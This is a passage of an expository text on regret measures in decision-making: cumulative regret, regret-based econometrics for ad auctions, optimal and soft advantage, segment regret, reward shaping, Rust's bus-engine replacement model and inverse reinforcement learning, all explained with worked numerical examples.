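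Both laboratory experiments told participants how the price moves, which makes such a belief less likely but does not rule it out. Telling them also does not help separate regret from the effect of a reference point. In a 2007 experiment by Summers and Duxbury, which Viefers and Strack discuss, people tended to sell winning assets and keep losing ones only if they had chosen the assets themselves. A reference point alone should have produced this tendency whether or not they had chosen the assets, whereas regret requires a decision to blame oneself for. However, the experiment did not concern past peaks.

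During roughly the first 20 rounds, the students in Berlin also tended to demand a higher price if the previous round had shown that they sold too early. People can learn from what they missed in this way without planning around regret, and it can improve their choices over time.

### Adding up regret over repeated choices

Cumulative regret measures how well someone does over a series of choices. It is the total payoff of the best single option in hindsight, minus the total payoff the person received.

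Suppose the stallholder works for five days and chooses between ice cream and soup each morning, with the same profits as before.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Sun | Rain | Sun | Sun | Rain | |
| Choice | Soup | Soup | Ice cream | Ice cream | Ice cream | |
| Profit | £40 | £50 | £80 | £80 | £20 | £270 |
| Ice cream every day | £80 | £20 | £80 | £80 | £20 | £280 |
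| Soup every day | £40 | £50 | £40 | £40 | £50 | £220 |

Selling ice cream every day would have earned £280, so the cumulative regret is £10, or £2 a day. The ex post regrets of the separate days add up to £70, with £40 on the first day and £30 on the last. Cumulative regret is smaller because it compares the stallholder with someone who sells the same thing every day, not with someone who always guesses the weather correctly. A stallholder who always guessed correctly would earn £340 and have a cumulative regret of −£60.

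A learner has "no regret", in the technical sense, if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below as the rounds go on. Simple methods achieve this. In one family, the learner keeps a weight for each option, reduces the weights of options that do badly, and chooses options with high weights more often. The learner doesn't need to predict the weather or know what causes it.

### Inferring a bidder's value from low regret

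Low cumulative regret is also a modest assumption about people, and economists have used it to infer what people want. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) applies it to auctions in which advertisers bid for space beside search results. Advertisers know roughly what a click is worth to them, but an observer sees only their bids.

The traditional approach assumes that bidders are in equilibrium, with each bid the best reply to all the others. That is hard to believe when the popularity of search terms keeps changing and the platform constantly runs experiments. Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that a bidder does not do much worse than they would have done with the best fixed bid.

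To see how this reveals a value, suppose an advertiser's bids brought in 10 clicks a day for £20. An observer uses the auction records to work out what two fixed bids would have produced if everyone else's bids had stayed the same.

| | Clicks a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 10 | £20 |
| Always a low bid | 6 | £6 |
| Always a high bid | 12 | £24 |

Let v be the value of a click, and ε (epsilon) the most regret per day that the observer is prepared to allow. The high bid would have brought 2 more clicks for £4 more, so the advertiser's regret about not using it is 2v − 4. The low bid would have brought 4 fewer clicks and saved £14, so the regret about that one is 14 − 4v. Neither may exceed ε:

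2v − 4 ≤ ε

14 − 4v ≤ ε

On a graph with v along the bottom and ε up the side, each condition allows the points on or above a straight line. The pairs that satisfy both conditions form a V-shaped region. Its lowest point is at v = £3 and ε = £2, so the advertiser's regret is at least £2 a day whatever a click is worth. If the observer allows a regret of £6 a day, a click could be worth anything from £2 to £5.

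A real auction has many possible bids, and each adds another line. Nekipelov and colleagues call the resulting region the rationalizable set. It has no dents or holes because it is what remains after straight cuts, and this shape makes it easy to compute. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) plots such regions for the nine advertisers who changed their bids most often in each of six markets.

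### Tests on people with known values

Real advertisers don't disclose what a click is worth to them, so researchers cannot use records from real auctions to check whether the inferred values are right. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, instead used data from an experiment in which people played a simulated stream of ad auctions. The experimenters had assigned the values, so they could compare every estimate with the true one. The low-regret estimates were at least as accurate as those based on equilibrium, although they assumed less about the players. They also had a bias that depended on the player's type, and more data alone would not remove this bias.

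The observer must still choose a single value from the region of possible pairs. Values near the tip of the V, where regret is lowest, may have almost as little regret, and a few unusual auctions could move the tip. Instead of choosing only the value at the tip, Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, treat values with lower regret as more likely. A parameter λ (lambda) controls how much more likely.

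For example, each candidate value can be given a weight of exp(−λ × regret). In the advertising example, values of £2, £3, £4 and £5 have regrets of £6, £2, £4 and £6. With λ = 0.5 and only these four candidates, their shares of the weight are about 8%, 61%, 22% and 8%, and the weighted average is £3.31. The average is above £3 because regret rises more slowly above £3 than below it. As λ increases, almost all the weight moves to £3. Nisan and Noti suggest a somewhat higher λ when the stakes are high or the players understand the game well, because players are then less likely to tolerate much regret.

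*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that the method predicted people's behaviour better than classical models did in several sets of experimental data. It also describes two later applications to online advertising. Alaei and colleagues (2019) used these methods to simulate bids, and Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) used them to predict bids. Noti and Syrgkanis predicted behaviour better than classical econometric methods did when conditions changed, such as the supply of advertising space. That is a demanding test, because a mistake about the bidder's value is more likely to show under changed conditions.

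An observer can narrow the set of possible values by assuming that bidders also have low swap regret. Swap regret is the most a bidder could have gained by choosing a replacement for each bid they used and making it every time they used that bid. Anyone with low swap regret also has low cumulative regret, but the reverse isn't true, so fewer values are compatible with the stricter assumption.

### When low regret is the wrong assumption

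The inference goes wrong if the person has high regret. Suppose the advertiser in the example values a click at £5 but bids too little out of caution. Their true regret is £6 a day, but the value with the least regret is still £3, and the observer cannot tell the difference from the bids alone. Beginners and people who set a bid and forget it could mislead an observer in the same way. So could an advertiser who wants to be seen at the top of the page and cares little about clicks. An observer can allow for more regret, but this widens the range of possible values until the observer learns little about the person.

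The calculation also assumes that everything else would have stayed the same if the person had chosen differently. This is reasonable for the stallholder, whose choice of stock does not affect the weather. It is less reasonable for the advertiser, because rivals might have responded to different bids. The assumption fails in chess, where a different move changes every position that follows. To judge how much a move hurt the player's chances, an observer has to estimate how the game would have gone after a different one.

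## The advantage function and how it differs from return

An observer can estimate the value of a chess position with best play, and its value if the player makes a particular move and plays perfectly afterwards. The second value minus the first is the move's optimal advantage. Optimal advantage is calculated the same way for any action in a Markov decision process. The segment regret of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of the amounts by which its actions fall short of the best available value.

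### Advantage under any policy and under the best one

An action's advantage depends on the policy that the person would otherwise follow:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

This is what the person gains or loses by making a single exception, taking action a once and then going back to the policy.

Suppose a dizzy walker in the corridor steps towards the goal three times out of four and away from it otherwise. Each step brings the walker half a cell closer on average, so the walk from cell 5 averages ten steps and V at cell 5 is −10. A step towards the goal leads to cell 4, from where the walker needs eight more steps on average, so Q is −9 and the advantage is +1. A step away leads to cell 6, which gives a Q of −13 and an advantage of −3. The advantages average zero when weighted by how often the walker takes each action. This is true of every policy, because V is the average of Q over the policy's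 choices.

The optimal advantage, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), assumes optimal choices after the action. V*(s) is the value of the best action, so A* is never positive. Each step gives a reward of −1, and V* at cell 5 is −5. A step towards the goal leaves four more steps, so Q* is −5 and A* is 0. A step away leaves six more, so Q* is −7 and A* is −2, because the walker takes one extra step going the wrong way and another coming back. These advantages are the same in every cell outside the goal.

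Of the two walkers who started at cell 5, the one who took two steps towards the goal has a segment regret of 0, and the one who took two steps away has a segment regret of 4. Both have a partial return of −2. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the same three figures for a similar pair of segments on a grid.

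### Where the idea came from

Advantage began as the solution to an engineering problem. Q-learning, a popular algorithm, estimates Q* for every state and action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, a technical report for the US Air Force, explained why this works badly when decisions follow each other quickly. A wrong action that lasts a split second rarely does much harm in the long run, so the Q-values of the actions in any one state are almost equal, even when the values of different states are far apart.

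At cell 1,000 of the corridor, for example, Q* is −1,000 for a step towards the goal and −1,002 for a step away. An error of half a percent in one estimate is enough to reverse their order. If the walker moves a tenth of a cell at a time, with a reward of −0.1 per move, the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.2. In the limit of continuous time the gap disappears, and the Q-values no longer contain any information about which way to move.

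Baird stored the value of each state separately from the advantage of each action. He also divided the advantage by the length of the time step, so that it would not shrink toward zero as the steps got shorter. In the corridor with tenth-of-a-cell moves, dividing −0.2 by 0.1 gives −2 again. He compared the two methods on a simple control problem, with 100 simulated learners of each kind. The learners that used advantages were slightly faster with long time steps and no noise, and more than 100,000 times faster with short time steps or noisy rewards.

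Most later work sets the time step to 1, which removes the division. Dayan and Singh, in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits*, describe the same contrast in a maze with a penalty for each move. The advantages might typically be −1, 0 or 1, while the values range up to the greatest distance from the goal.

This contrast also matters for explaining behaviour. A person's expected return depends largely on their situation, which they may not have chosen. The advantage removes the situation's contribution and leaves the difference made by the action.

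### Adding up the regret of a segment

If chance plays no part, the action value is simply the reward plus the value of the next state. With no discounting, the regret of one step is then

V*(s) − r − V*(s′)

and the regret of two successive steps is

[V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)] = V*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁) − V*(s₂)

The value of the state in the middle cancels out. The same happens to every intermediate state in a longer segment, which mathematicians call telescoping. What remains is

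segment regret = V*(first state) − partial return − V*(last state)

For the walker who went from cell 5 to cell 7, this is −5 + 2 + 7 = 4, as before. (In a discounted task, the cancellation still works if each later term is shrunk by the discount factor once for every step of delay.)

Reversing the signs gives the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus the value of the last state minus the value of the first. This change is −4 for the walker who went away from the goal. In a deterministic task, it equals the negative of segment regret, so an observer can score a segment from its rewards and the values of its first and last states, without working out the best action at every step.

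The identity also shows when regret and partial return agree. If two segments start in the same state and end in the same state, they have the same start and end values, so the segment with the higher partial return has the lower regret by the same amount. Knox and colleagues point out an important case, in which both segments start in the same state and run until the task ends. Nothing more can be earned after that, so the final state always has a value of zero. Dayan and Singh describe another case, in which behaviour ends where it began. A walker who steps away from the goal and back has a partial return of −2 and a regret of 2.

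Short clips of behaviour usually meet neither condition. They begin and end in states of different value, which partial return does not account for.

### Taking luck out

Suppose a person can either buy the only available lottery ticket or keep the money. The ticket costs 1 and has a 0.001 probability of paying 100. Keeping the money gives 0, and buying gives −1 + 0.001 × 100 = −0.9 on average. So V* is 0, Q* for buying is −0.9, and buying has a regret of 0.9.

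If the ticket wins, the partial return is 99. Nothing of value remains afterwards, so the change in expected return is also 99. Segment regret is still 0.9, because it depends only on what the purchase was worth when the person made it.

The telescoping identity fails here because Q* is an average over everything that could have happened, while the segment contains only what did happen. The difference between them is luck:

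luck = r + V*(s′) − Q*(s,a)

For the winning ticket it is 99 + 0.9 = 99.9, and for a losing one it is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. These average out to zero over many tickets, as luck always does. Knox and colleagues add the luck of each step to the formula for a task without chance:

[V*(s) − r − V*(s′)] + [r + V*(s′) − Q*(s,a)] = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

The reward and the value of the next state disappear, which leaves the negative of the optimal advantage. Without the added term, an unlucky run of perfect decisions could have more regret than a lucky run of bad ones. With it, a segment has zero regret if every action in it was a best one, and positive regret otherwise. Over a whole undiscounted segment,

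change in expected return = total luck − segment regret

For the winning ticket, this is 99.9 − 0.9 = 99.

In their original paper, Knox and colleagues gathered human preferences only for a task without chance, and such preferences cannot distinguish change in expected return from segment regret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues propose treating the two measures as different models of what people prefer. Their example is a delivery vehicle that can enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random. One of the exits has a sheep on it, and hitting the sheep loses 50 points and ends the run. Change in expected return is higher for the vehicle that ends up better off, while segment regret is lower for the one that made better decisions.

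Segment regret also differs from ex post regret, the measure in Savage's tables. Ex post regret depends on how chance turned out, while segment regret is closer to a measure of how good the decisions were. Someone who turns down the ticket and then learns that it would have won has an ex post regret of 99, but a segment regret of 0, because turning it down was the right decision. Someone who buys a losing ticket has an ex post regret of 1 and a segment regret of 0.9. The ex post measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of "regret", since people who miss a jackpot tend to feel regret.

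### From single decisions to whole policies

Scoring each decision separately might seem to lose sight of the return, which is what the decision-maker is supposed to maximise. A result known as the performance-difference lemma shows that it does not. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any two policies, which can be labelled old and new:

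V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = the expected value of A_old(s₀,a₀) + γA_old(s₁,a₁) + γ²A_old(s₂,a₂) + …

The states and actions on the right are those that occur under the new policy, but the advantages are those of the old one.

The dizzy walker shows why this holds. Suppose the walker takes one sober step from cell 5 and is then dizzy again. The expected return rises by the advantage of that step, which is 1. If the walker stays sober for a second step, from cell 4 towards the goal, the expected return rises by that step's advantage, which is also 1. After five sober steps the walker has reached the goal and the total gain is 5, which equals the difference between the best value, −5, and the dizzy walker's value, −10. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the general result in the same way, by following the new policy for one step, accounting for the change, and repeating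 the argument from the next state.

The lemma is most useful here with the best policy in the role of the old one. The dizzy walker takes ten steps from cell 5 on average, of which 2.5 go the wrong way. Each wrong step has an optimal advantage of −2, so the advantages add up to −5 on average, again the full difference between the two policies. In general, with discounted terms where the task has discounting,

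V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = the expected regret of the whole run

From a given starting state, the policy that minimises expected regret therefore also maximises expected return. The two scores differ in how they divide the total among the steps. Partial return counts a reward when it arrives, while regret counts a loss when a decision makes it unavoidable. In chess, the reward comes only at the end of the game, but regret counts the loss at the blunder that caused it.

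Kakade and Langford used the lemma to warn designers of learning algorithms that a learner may find little advantage in any alternative it tests, yet still be far from the best policy. This can happen when it tests alternatives only in the states it usually visits, because the best policy leads to other states. Optimal advantages avoid this problem because they account for where the best policy would lead, but calculating them requires knowing that policy.

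### Repeated choices in a single state

The stallholder from the earlier sections faces the same choice every morning, and today's stock does not affect tomorrow's weather. This is a decision problem with only one state. Whatever the stallholder sells, the expected profit from the remaining days is the same, so it cancels out of the advantage:

A*(a) = average profit of a − average profit of the best option

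With sun and rain equally likely, ice cream earns an average of £50 a day and soup £45. Ice cream therefore has an optimal advantage of £0 and soup has one of −£5. A stallholder who sells soup on two days and ice cream on three has a total advantage of −£10. Their expected profit over the five days is £240, £10 less than the £250 expected from selling ice cream every day. Expected regret, measured against the option that is best on average, is thus the negative of the summed optimal advantages.

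Segment regret differs from cumulative regret, which compares earnings with those of the best single option in hindsight. If it rained on all five days, this stallholder would have earned £160, whereas selling soup every day would have earned £250. The cumulative regret would be £90, but the segment regret would still be £10. Even a stallholder who sold ice cream every day, and so made no mistakes, would average about £20 of cumulative regret a week, because soup earns more whenever it rains on three or more of the five days.

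### Different rewards with the same advantages

Engineers often add extra rewards to a task to guide a learner. They call this reward shaping, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of training animals in steps. The extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a program that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were teaching to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

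The corridor has the same weakness. If each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, its reward becomes 2, while a step away still has a reward of −1. A walker who paces back and forth gains 1 every two steps and has no reason to finish.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward of each step

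γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let the potential be −3 times the cell number. A step towards the goal then earns a bonus of 3 and a step away incurs a penalty of 3, so the walker gains nothing by pacing back and forth. Every walk from cell 5 to the goal earns a net bonus of 15, regardless of detours.

More generally, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, as the values did in the telescoping identity. From state s onwards, shaping adds −Φ(s) to the expected return of every course of action. Q*(s,a) and V*(s) therefore change by the same amount, and their difference, the optimal advantage, does not change. At cell 5, V* rises from −5 to 10 and Q* for a step away rises from −7 to 8, but the advantage of stepping away stays at −2. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the operations researcher Evan Porteus had published a similar result in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved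 a converse, that without further knowledge of the task only bonuses of this form are certain to preserve the best policies.

Partial returns do change. The walker who approached the goal now has a partial return of 4 and the one who retreated has −8, although the two were equal before. By contrast, as the first section showed, adding a constant to every reward in the corridor leaves the difference in partial return between the walkers unchanged but can make it best to avoid the goal forever.

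If the potential Φ is V* itself, the shaped rewards are the optimal advantages. In the corridor, a step from cell 5 towards the goal then has a shaped reward of −1 − 4 + 5 = 0, and a step away has −1 − 6 + 5 = −2. Partial return and negated regret can therefore be the same number under two different descriptions of a task. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues prove that a learner that mistakes optimal advantages for rewards will still find the best policies, provided the advantages are exact. The highest reward available in every state is then zero, so the learner does best by choosing a zero-reward action each time, and those are the best actions in the original task. An observer who sees only advantages cannot tell which of the many reward functions related by shaping a person started with.

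### Hard cases

Buying a winning lottery ticket is a bad decision that turns out well, and a good decision can also turn out badly. In an example from Knox and colleagues' first paper, a person can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it has zero regret whether it wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. Partial return still ranks losing the gamble last. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, taking the gamble would have a regret of 0.5 and playing safe would have none, but partial return would still rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last.

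Bad starting points cause a different kind of disagreement. Knox and colleagues describe two drivers near a brick wall. One starts in safety and steers towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. The other starts on course for a crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the scrape has a reward of −5, the crash would have a reward of −100, and a safe car has a value of 0. The reckless driver's partial return is 0, because the crash happens after the clip ends, and the skilful driver's is −5. Regret is 100 for the reckless driver and 0 for the skilful one, which seems the more sensible ranking.

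Judging behavior by regret is less obviously sensible when the start is hopeless. Imagine a driver whose brakes and steering have failed just in front of a wall. Every action leads to the crash, so every action is a best action and the driver has zero regret, as does one who drives perfectly along an empty road. Someone comparing clips of the two drives could fairly say that neither driver made a mistake, but would still prefer one clip if asked which they would rather see again.

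Two good decisions can also start from unequal positions. One walker steps from cell 1 into the goal, and another steps from cell 50 to cell 49. Both have a partial return of −1 and a regret of 0. The change in expected return is also the same, because each walker did as well as their starting cell allowed. A person who prefers the walker who arrives must be using another score. One candidate is bootstrapped return, examined later, which adds the person's estimate of the last state's value to the partial return and leaves out the first state's value. If the person estimates values correctly, the scores in these cases are as follows.

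| | Partial return | Change in expected return | Bootstrapped return | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket that wins | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0.9 |
| Buys a ticket that loses | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Steers towards the wall | 0 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Crashes after the controls fail | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Steps from cell 1 into the goal | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
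| Steps from cell 50 to cell 49 | −1 | 0 | −50 | 0 |

Higher is better in every column except the last. The differences come from what each measure takes into account:

| | Rewards in the segment | Value of the first state | Value of the last state | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Counted as received | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |
| Change in expected return | Counted as received | Subtracted, assuming best play | Added, assuming best play | Counted |
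| Bootstrapped return | Counted as received | Ignored | Added, as the person estimates it | Counted |
| Segment regret | Averaged over chance at each step | Used as the standard for the first decision | Averaged over chance, assuming best play | Removed |

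## Explaining the actions people choose by their advantage

A walker at cell 5 of the corridor can step towards the goal or away from it, but cannot choose to be at cell 1 instead. Both options start from the same state, so the value of that state cannot affect the choice between them. To see this in the formula, suppose a person follows the logistic rule with action value as the score:

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

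The sum runs over every action b available in s. The noise level τ (tau), which was 1 in the earlier examples, sets how often the person picks an inferior action. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a), every term contains the same factor exp(V(s)/τ), which cancels:

P(a in s) = exp(A(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(A(s,b)/τ)

The advantages of the two steps differ by 2 in every cell of the corridor, so the rule predicts that the walker will step towards the goal 88% of the time, whether it is in cell 5 or cell 1,000.

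An observer can also infer the gap in advantage between two actions from how often a person chooses each. If someone chooses one action 80% of the time and the other 20%, the odds are 4 to 1, and the gap is log 4, or about 1.39, at a noise level of 1. At a noise level of 2, it would be 2.77. The observer can infer only the ratio of the gap to the noise level from the choices alone, so they can't tell whether the person is careless with a lot at stake or careful with little at stake.

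Within one state, then, action value and advantage explain choices in the same way, so the actions people take there can't be evidence for one over the other. Those actions can be evidence against immediate reward, which is −1 for either step and so predicts that people will choose each step equally often. Distinguishing action value from advantage requires comparing behaviour that starts in different states.

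### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists call these dynamic discrete choice models. The classic example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher had to decide whether to replace each bus's engine. A replacement cost thousands of dollars upfront but reduced maintenance costs and the risk of breakdowns for years.

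Rust fitted the model to ten years of records for 104 buses, or 8,156 monthly decisions. Across the whole fleet, the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. If mileage were all that mattered, Zurcher would have replaced every engine at the same threshold.

In Rust's explanation, Zurcher knew things that the records left out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a shortage of space in the workshop. The model represents this information as a random amount added to the payoff of each option. If these amounts are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices follow the logistic rule exactly. Zurcher then always picks the better option, and his choices look inconsistent only to an observer who knows less.

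Rust used maximum likelihood to estimate the cost of a replacement and how fast maintenance costs rise with mileage. The estimates were in units of noise, so Rust used the actual cost of an engine to convert them into dollars.

For the buses bought in 1975, a replacement cost 10.1 units, or $7,513, so one unit is about $746. Replacing a brand-new engine gains nothing, so the gap in value between keeping and replacing it is the full $7,513, and the model predicts a replacement about once in 24,000 months. At very high mileages, the predicted chance of replacement levels off at about 7% a month. That is odds of 13 to 1 in favour of keeping the engine, which correspond to a gap of 2.6 units, or about $1,900.

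The model also explains why Zurcher replaced the engines of newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of older buses, even though they cost about 25% more to replace. According to the estimates, he expected monthly maintenance costs to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by $1.70 on the older ones.

To test whether Zurcher looked ahead, Rust then fitted a version of the model in which he cared only about the current month. The forward-looking version fitted better, but the evidence was modest, with p-values of 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the older ones. The short-sighted version can almost match his decisions if maintenance costs rise much faster with mileage. By the same conversion into dollars, they would have to rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses. A bus with 300,000 miles would then cost about $7,500 a month more to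 run than one with a new engine, which Rust considered implausible.

When Rust allowed maintenance costs to vary with mileage in any way, the two versions fitted equally well. The case that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depends on outside knowledge of what buses cost to run. Zurcher himself provided some of it, saying that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. When Rust asked him which predicted curve best represented his decisions, he picked the ones that level off at 7% or 8%.

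A weak point is the assumption that the hidden information is independent from month to month. A bus that rattles in March will probably still rattle in April, and Rust's own test rejected the assumption for the newer buses.

### From choice frequencies to values

Rust's method has to solve the whole decision problem again for every set of costs that the computer tries. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe in a survey of the field. It turns the logistic rule around:

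Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = τ × [log P(a in s) − log P(b in s)]

An observer estimates the probabilities on the right by counting how often people choose each action in each state. The formula then gives the differences in value without any planning calculation. Economists call this the Hotz-Miller inversion.

The inversion gives differences in value between actions in the same state, but an extra assumption can turn these into differences between states. In Rust's model, replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, so replacement has the same value at any mileage. Keeping a new engine is worth $7,513 more than replacing it, and keeping a very old one is worth $1,900 more than replacing it, so keeping the old engine is worth about $5,600 less than keeping the new one.

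The method needs reliable frequencies. Few of Rust's buses went far beyond 300,000 miles, and at those mileages the observed replacement rate could be 0 or 1 depending on a single bus. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the inversion fails unless the observer smooths the data first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) follows a similar two-step plan, training a classifier to predict the person's actions and then using regressions to recover the rewards.

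### Goals for machines to copy

Computer scientists wanted to infer rewards from behavior because a programmer may be unable to write down what good driving is, for example, but can record good drivers. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that every observed action is optimal.

Too many reward functions fit this assumption. If every reward is zero, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives by the widest margin. In the corridor, a penalty of 0 per step gives a margin of 0 between the two actions, a penalty of 1 gives 2, and a penalty of 10 gives 20. The method also has to limit the size of the rewards, or the margin could grow without bound.

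A margin works poorly for people who make mistakes. If a walker steps towards the goal 99 times and away from it once in the same cell, an observer who assumes that every chosen action is best would have to conclude that the two actions are equally good and that the walker doesn't care which one they take.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, allows for mistakes by applying the logistic rule to Q*. The observer starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it after every action. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at cell 0 or cell 10, and the walker starts at cell 5. The probability of a step towards cell 0 is 88% if the goal is there and 12% if it is at cell 10. After one such step, the observer is 88% sure that the goal is at cell 0, and after two steps 98% sure. A step the other way would reduce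 this confidence without ruling out either cell.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues used a different method, called maximum entropy, which looks for policies that match the person's average totals, such as the distance driven and the number of hills climbed. Many policies may match, so the method picks the most random one to avoid assuming anything beyond the data. The resulting policy again follows the logistic rule. Rawat and Rust describe an application of inverse reinforcement learning in which engineers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips.

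### Soft advantage

Rust started from a manager with hidden information and Ziebart from a principle about randomness, but they arrived at essentially the same model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves the equivalence. The model differs from the Bayesian one because its values take future randomness into account. It replaces the largest action value in a state with a "soft" maximum:

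V_soft(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q_soft(s,b)/τ)

Q_soft(s,a) = the expected value of r + γV_soft(s′)

The first equation can be rewritten to say that the sum of the exponentials is exp(V_soft(s)/τ). That sum is also the bottom of the fraction in the logistic rule, so

P(a in s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a)/τ) / exp(V_soft(s)/τ)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

τ log P(a in s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)

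The right-hand side is the soft advantage, so under this model an action's soft advantage equals the noise level times the logarithm of the action's probability. An observer who knows how often a person takes each action can therefore compute the soft advantages, up to a factor of the noise level, without knowing the rewards.

The soft advantage differs from the ordinary optimal advantage. The two compare as follows for the corridor with a noise level of 1.

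| | Ordinary | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cell 5 | −5 | −4.12 |
| Advantage of a step towards the goal | 0 | −0.18 |
| Advantage of a step away | −2 | −1.82 |
| Chance of a step towards the goal | 88% | 84% |

The soft value of cell 5 is higher because the walker gets something extra along the way. In Rust's version, the extra comes from hidden payoffs. Someone who can pick whichever option looks better that day does better on average than the visible rewards suggest. In the machine-learning version, the extra is a bonus for acting unpredictably, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about that for its own sake. In both versions, the walker loses a little less by taking a detour, so it takes more of them. An observer who saw 88% and assumed the soft model would infer a penalty of 1.13 per step instead of 1.

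A best action has an ordinary advantage of zero, but its soft advantage is negative whenever the person might have done something else. A driver at a junction with ten equally good roads can take any of them without making a mistake, but with a noise level of 1, each road has a soft advantage of −2.3, the logarithm of one tenth. Ordinary advantages add up to the negative of segment regret, while soft advantages add up to the noise level times the log-probability of the whole series of actions. The sum of soft advantages therefore measures how unlikely the behaviour was, which depends only partly on how bad it was.

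### Many rewards, one pattern of behaviour

Rust's model divides mileage into 90 ranges with two actions in each, so there are 180 possible rewards, but the data contain only 90 independent choice frequencies. Every problem of this kind has the same shortage, because each state has one more reward than independent frequencies.

People's choices don't fully reveal their reward function, because reward shaping changes the rewards but leaves every advantage unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a change in the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged exactly when the change, treated as a reward function on its own, gives zero advantage to the actions the person takes.

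An extreme case is to use the log-probabilities themselves as the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that this always reproduces the observed behaviour. In the corridor, a step towards the goal would have a reward of −0.18 and a step away −1.82. The soft value of every state is then the logarithm of 0.84 + 0.16, which is zero, so this imaginary walker never thinks ahead and only dislikes stepping one way more than the other. Observing more walks in the same corridor could not distinguish this walker from one who wants to reach the goal quickly.

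Changing the corridor could distinguish the two walkers. Suppose a door at cell 6 now ends the walk, so that a walker at cell 5 can finish by taking one step away from the old goal. The walker who dislikes long walks now takes that step 81% of the time. The walker who never thinks ahead still takes it only 16% of the time, because where a step leads makes no difference to this walker. An observer who had inferred the wrong reward function would badly mispredict the new behaviour, even though that function explained the old behaviour perfectly.

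Researchers narrow down the rewards in several ways:

- They can assume a simple formula, as Rust did when he made maintenance costs rise in a straight line.
- They can fix the reward of one action in every state, called an anchor. Peter Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for people who read fiction in instalments, by assuming that a reader who stops gets nothing more from the story.
- They can watch people in a second environment. In 2021, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the rewards up to a constant.

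A wrong anchor does not make the model fit any worse, so the observer cannot detect the error from the fit. A better test is whether the model predicts behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, including the one on fiction, in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

### People who plan badly

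These methods recover the advantages that people act on, which may differ from the true ones. A driver who doesn't know about a shortcut will take the long road every day, and an observer who assumes the driver plans well may conclude that the driver prefers the long road. Similarly, the $3.75 in Rust's study reflects what Zurcher seemed to believe about maintenance costs, and Rust had no maintenance bills to compare it with.

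If a person's goal is clear, an observer can assume it and infer the person's beliefs instead. Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this for professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve and presumably want to win the game. They argued that the players serve suboptimally because they have distorted beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. Another 2025 study attributed people's mistakes in laboratory experiments to beliefs that depart from the standard rules of probability. Rawat and Rust note that there has been little work on distinguishing false beliefs from an inability to find the best action.

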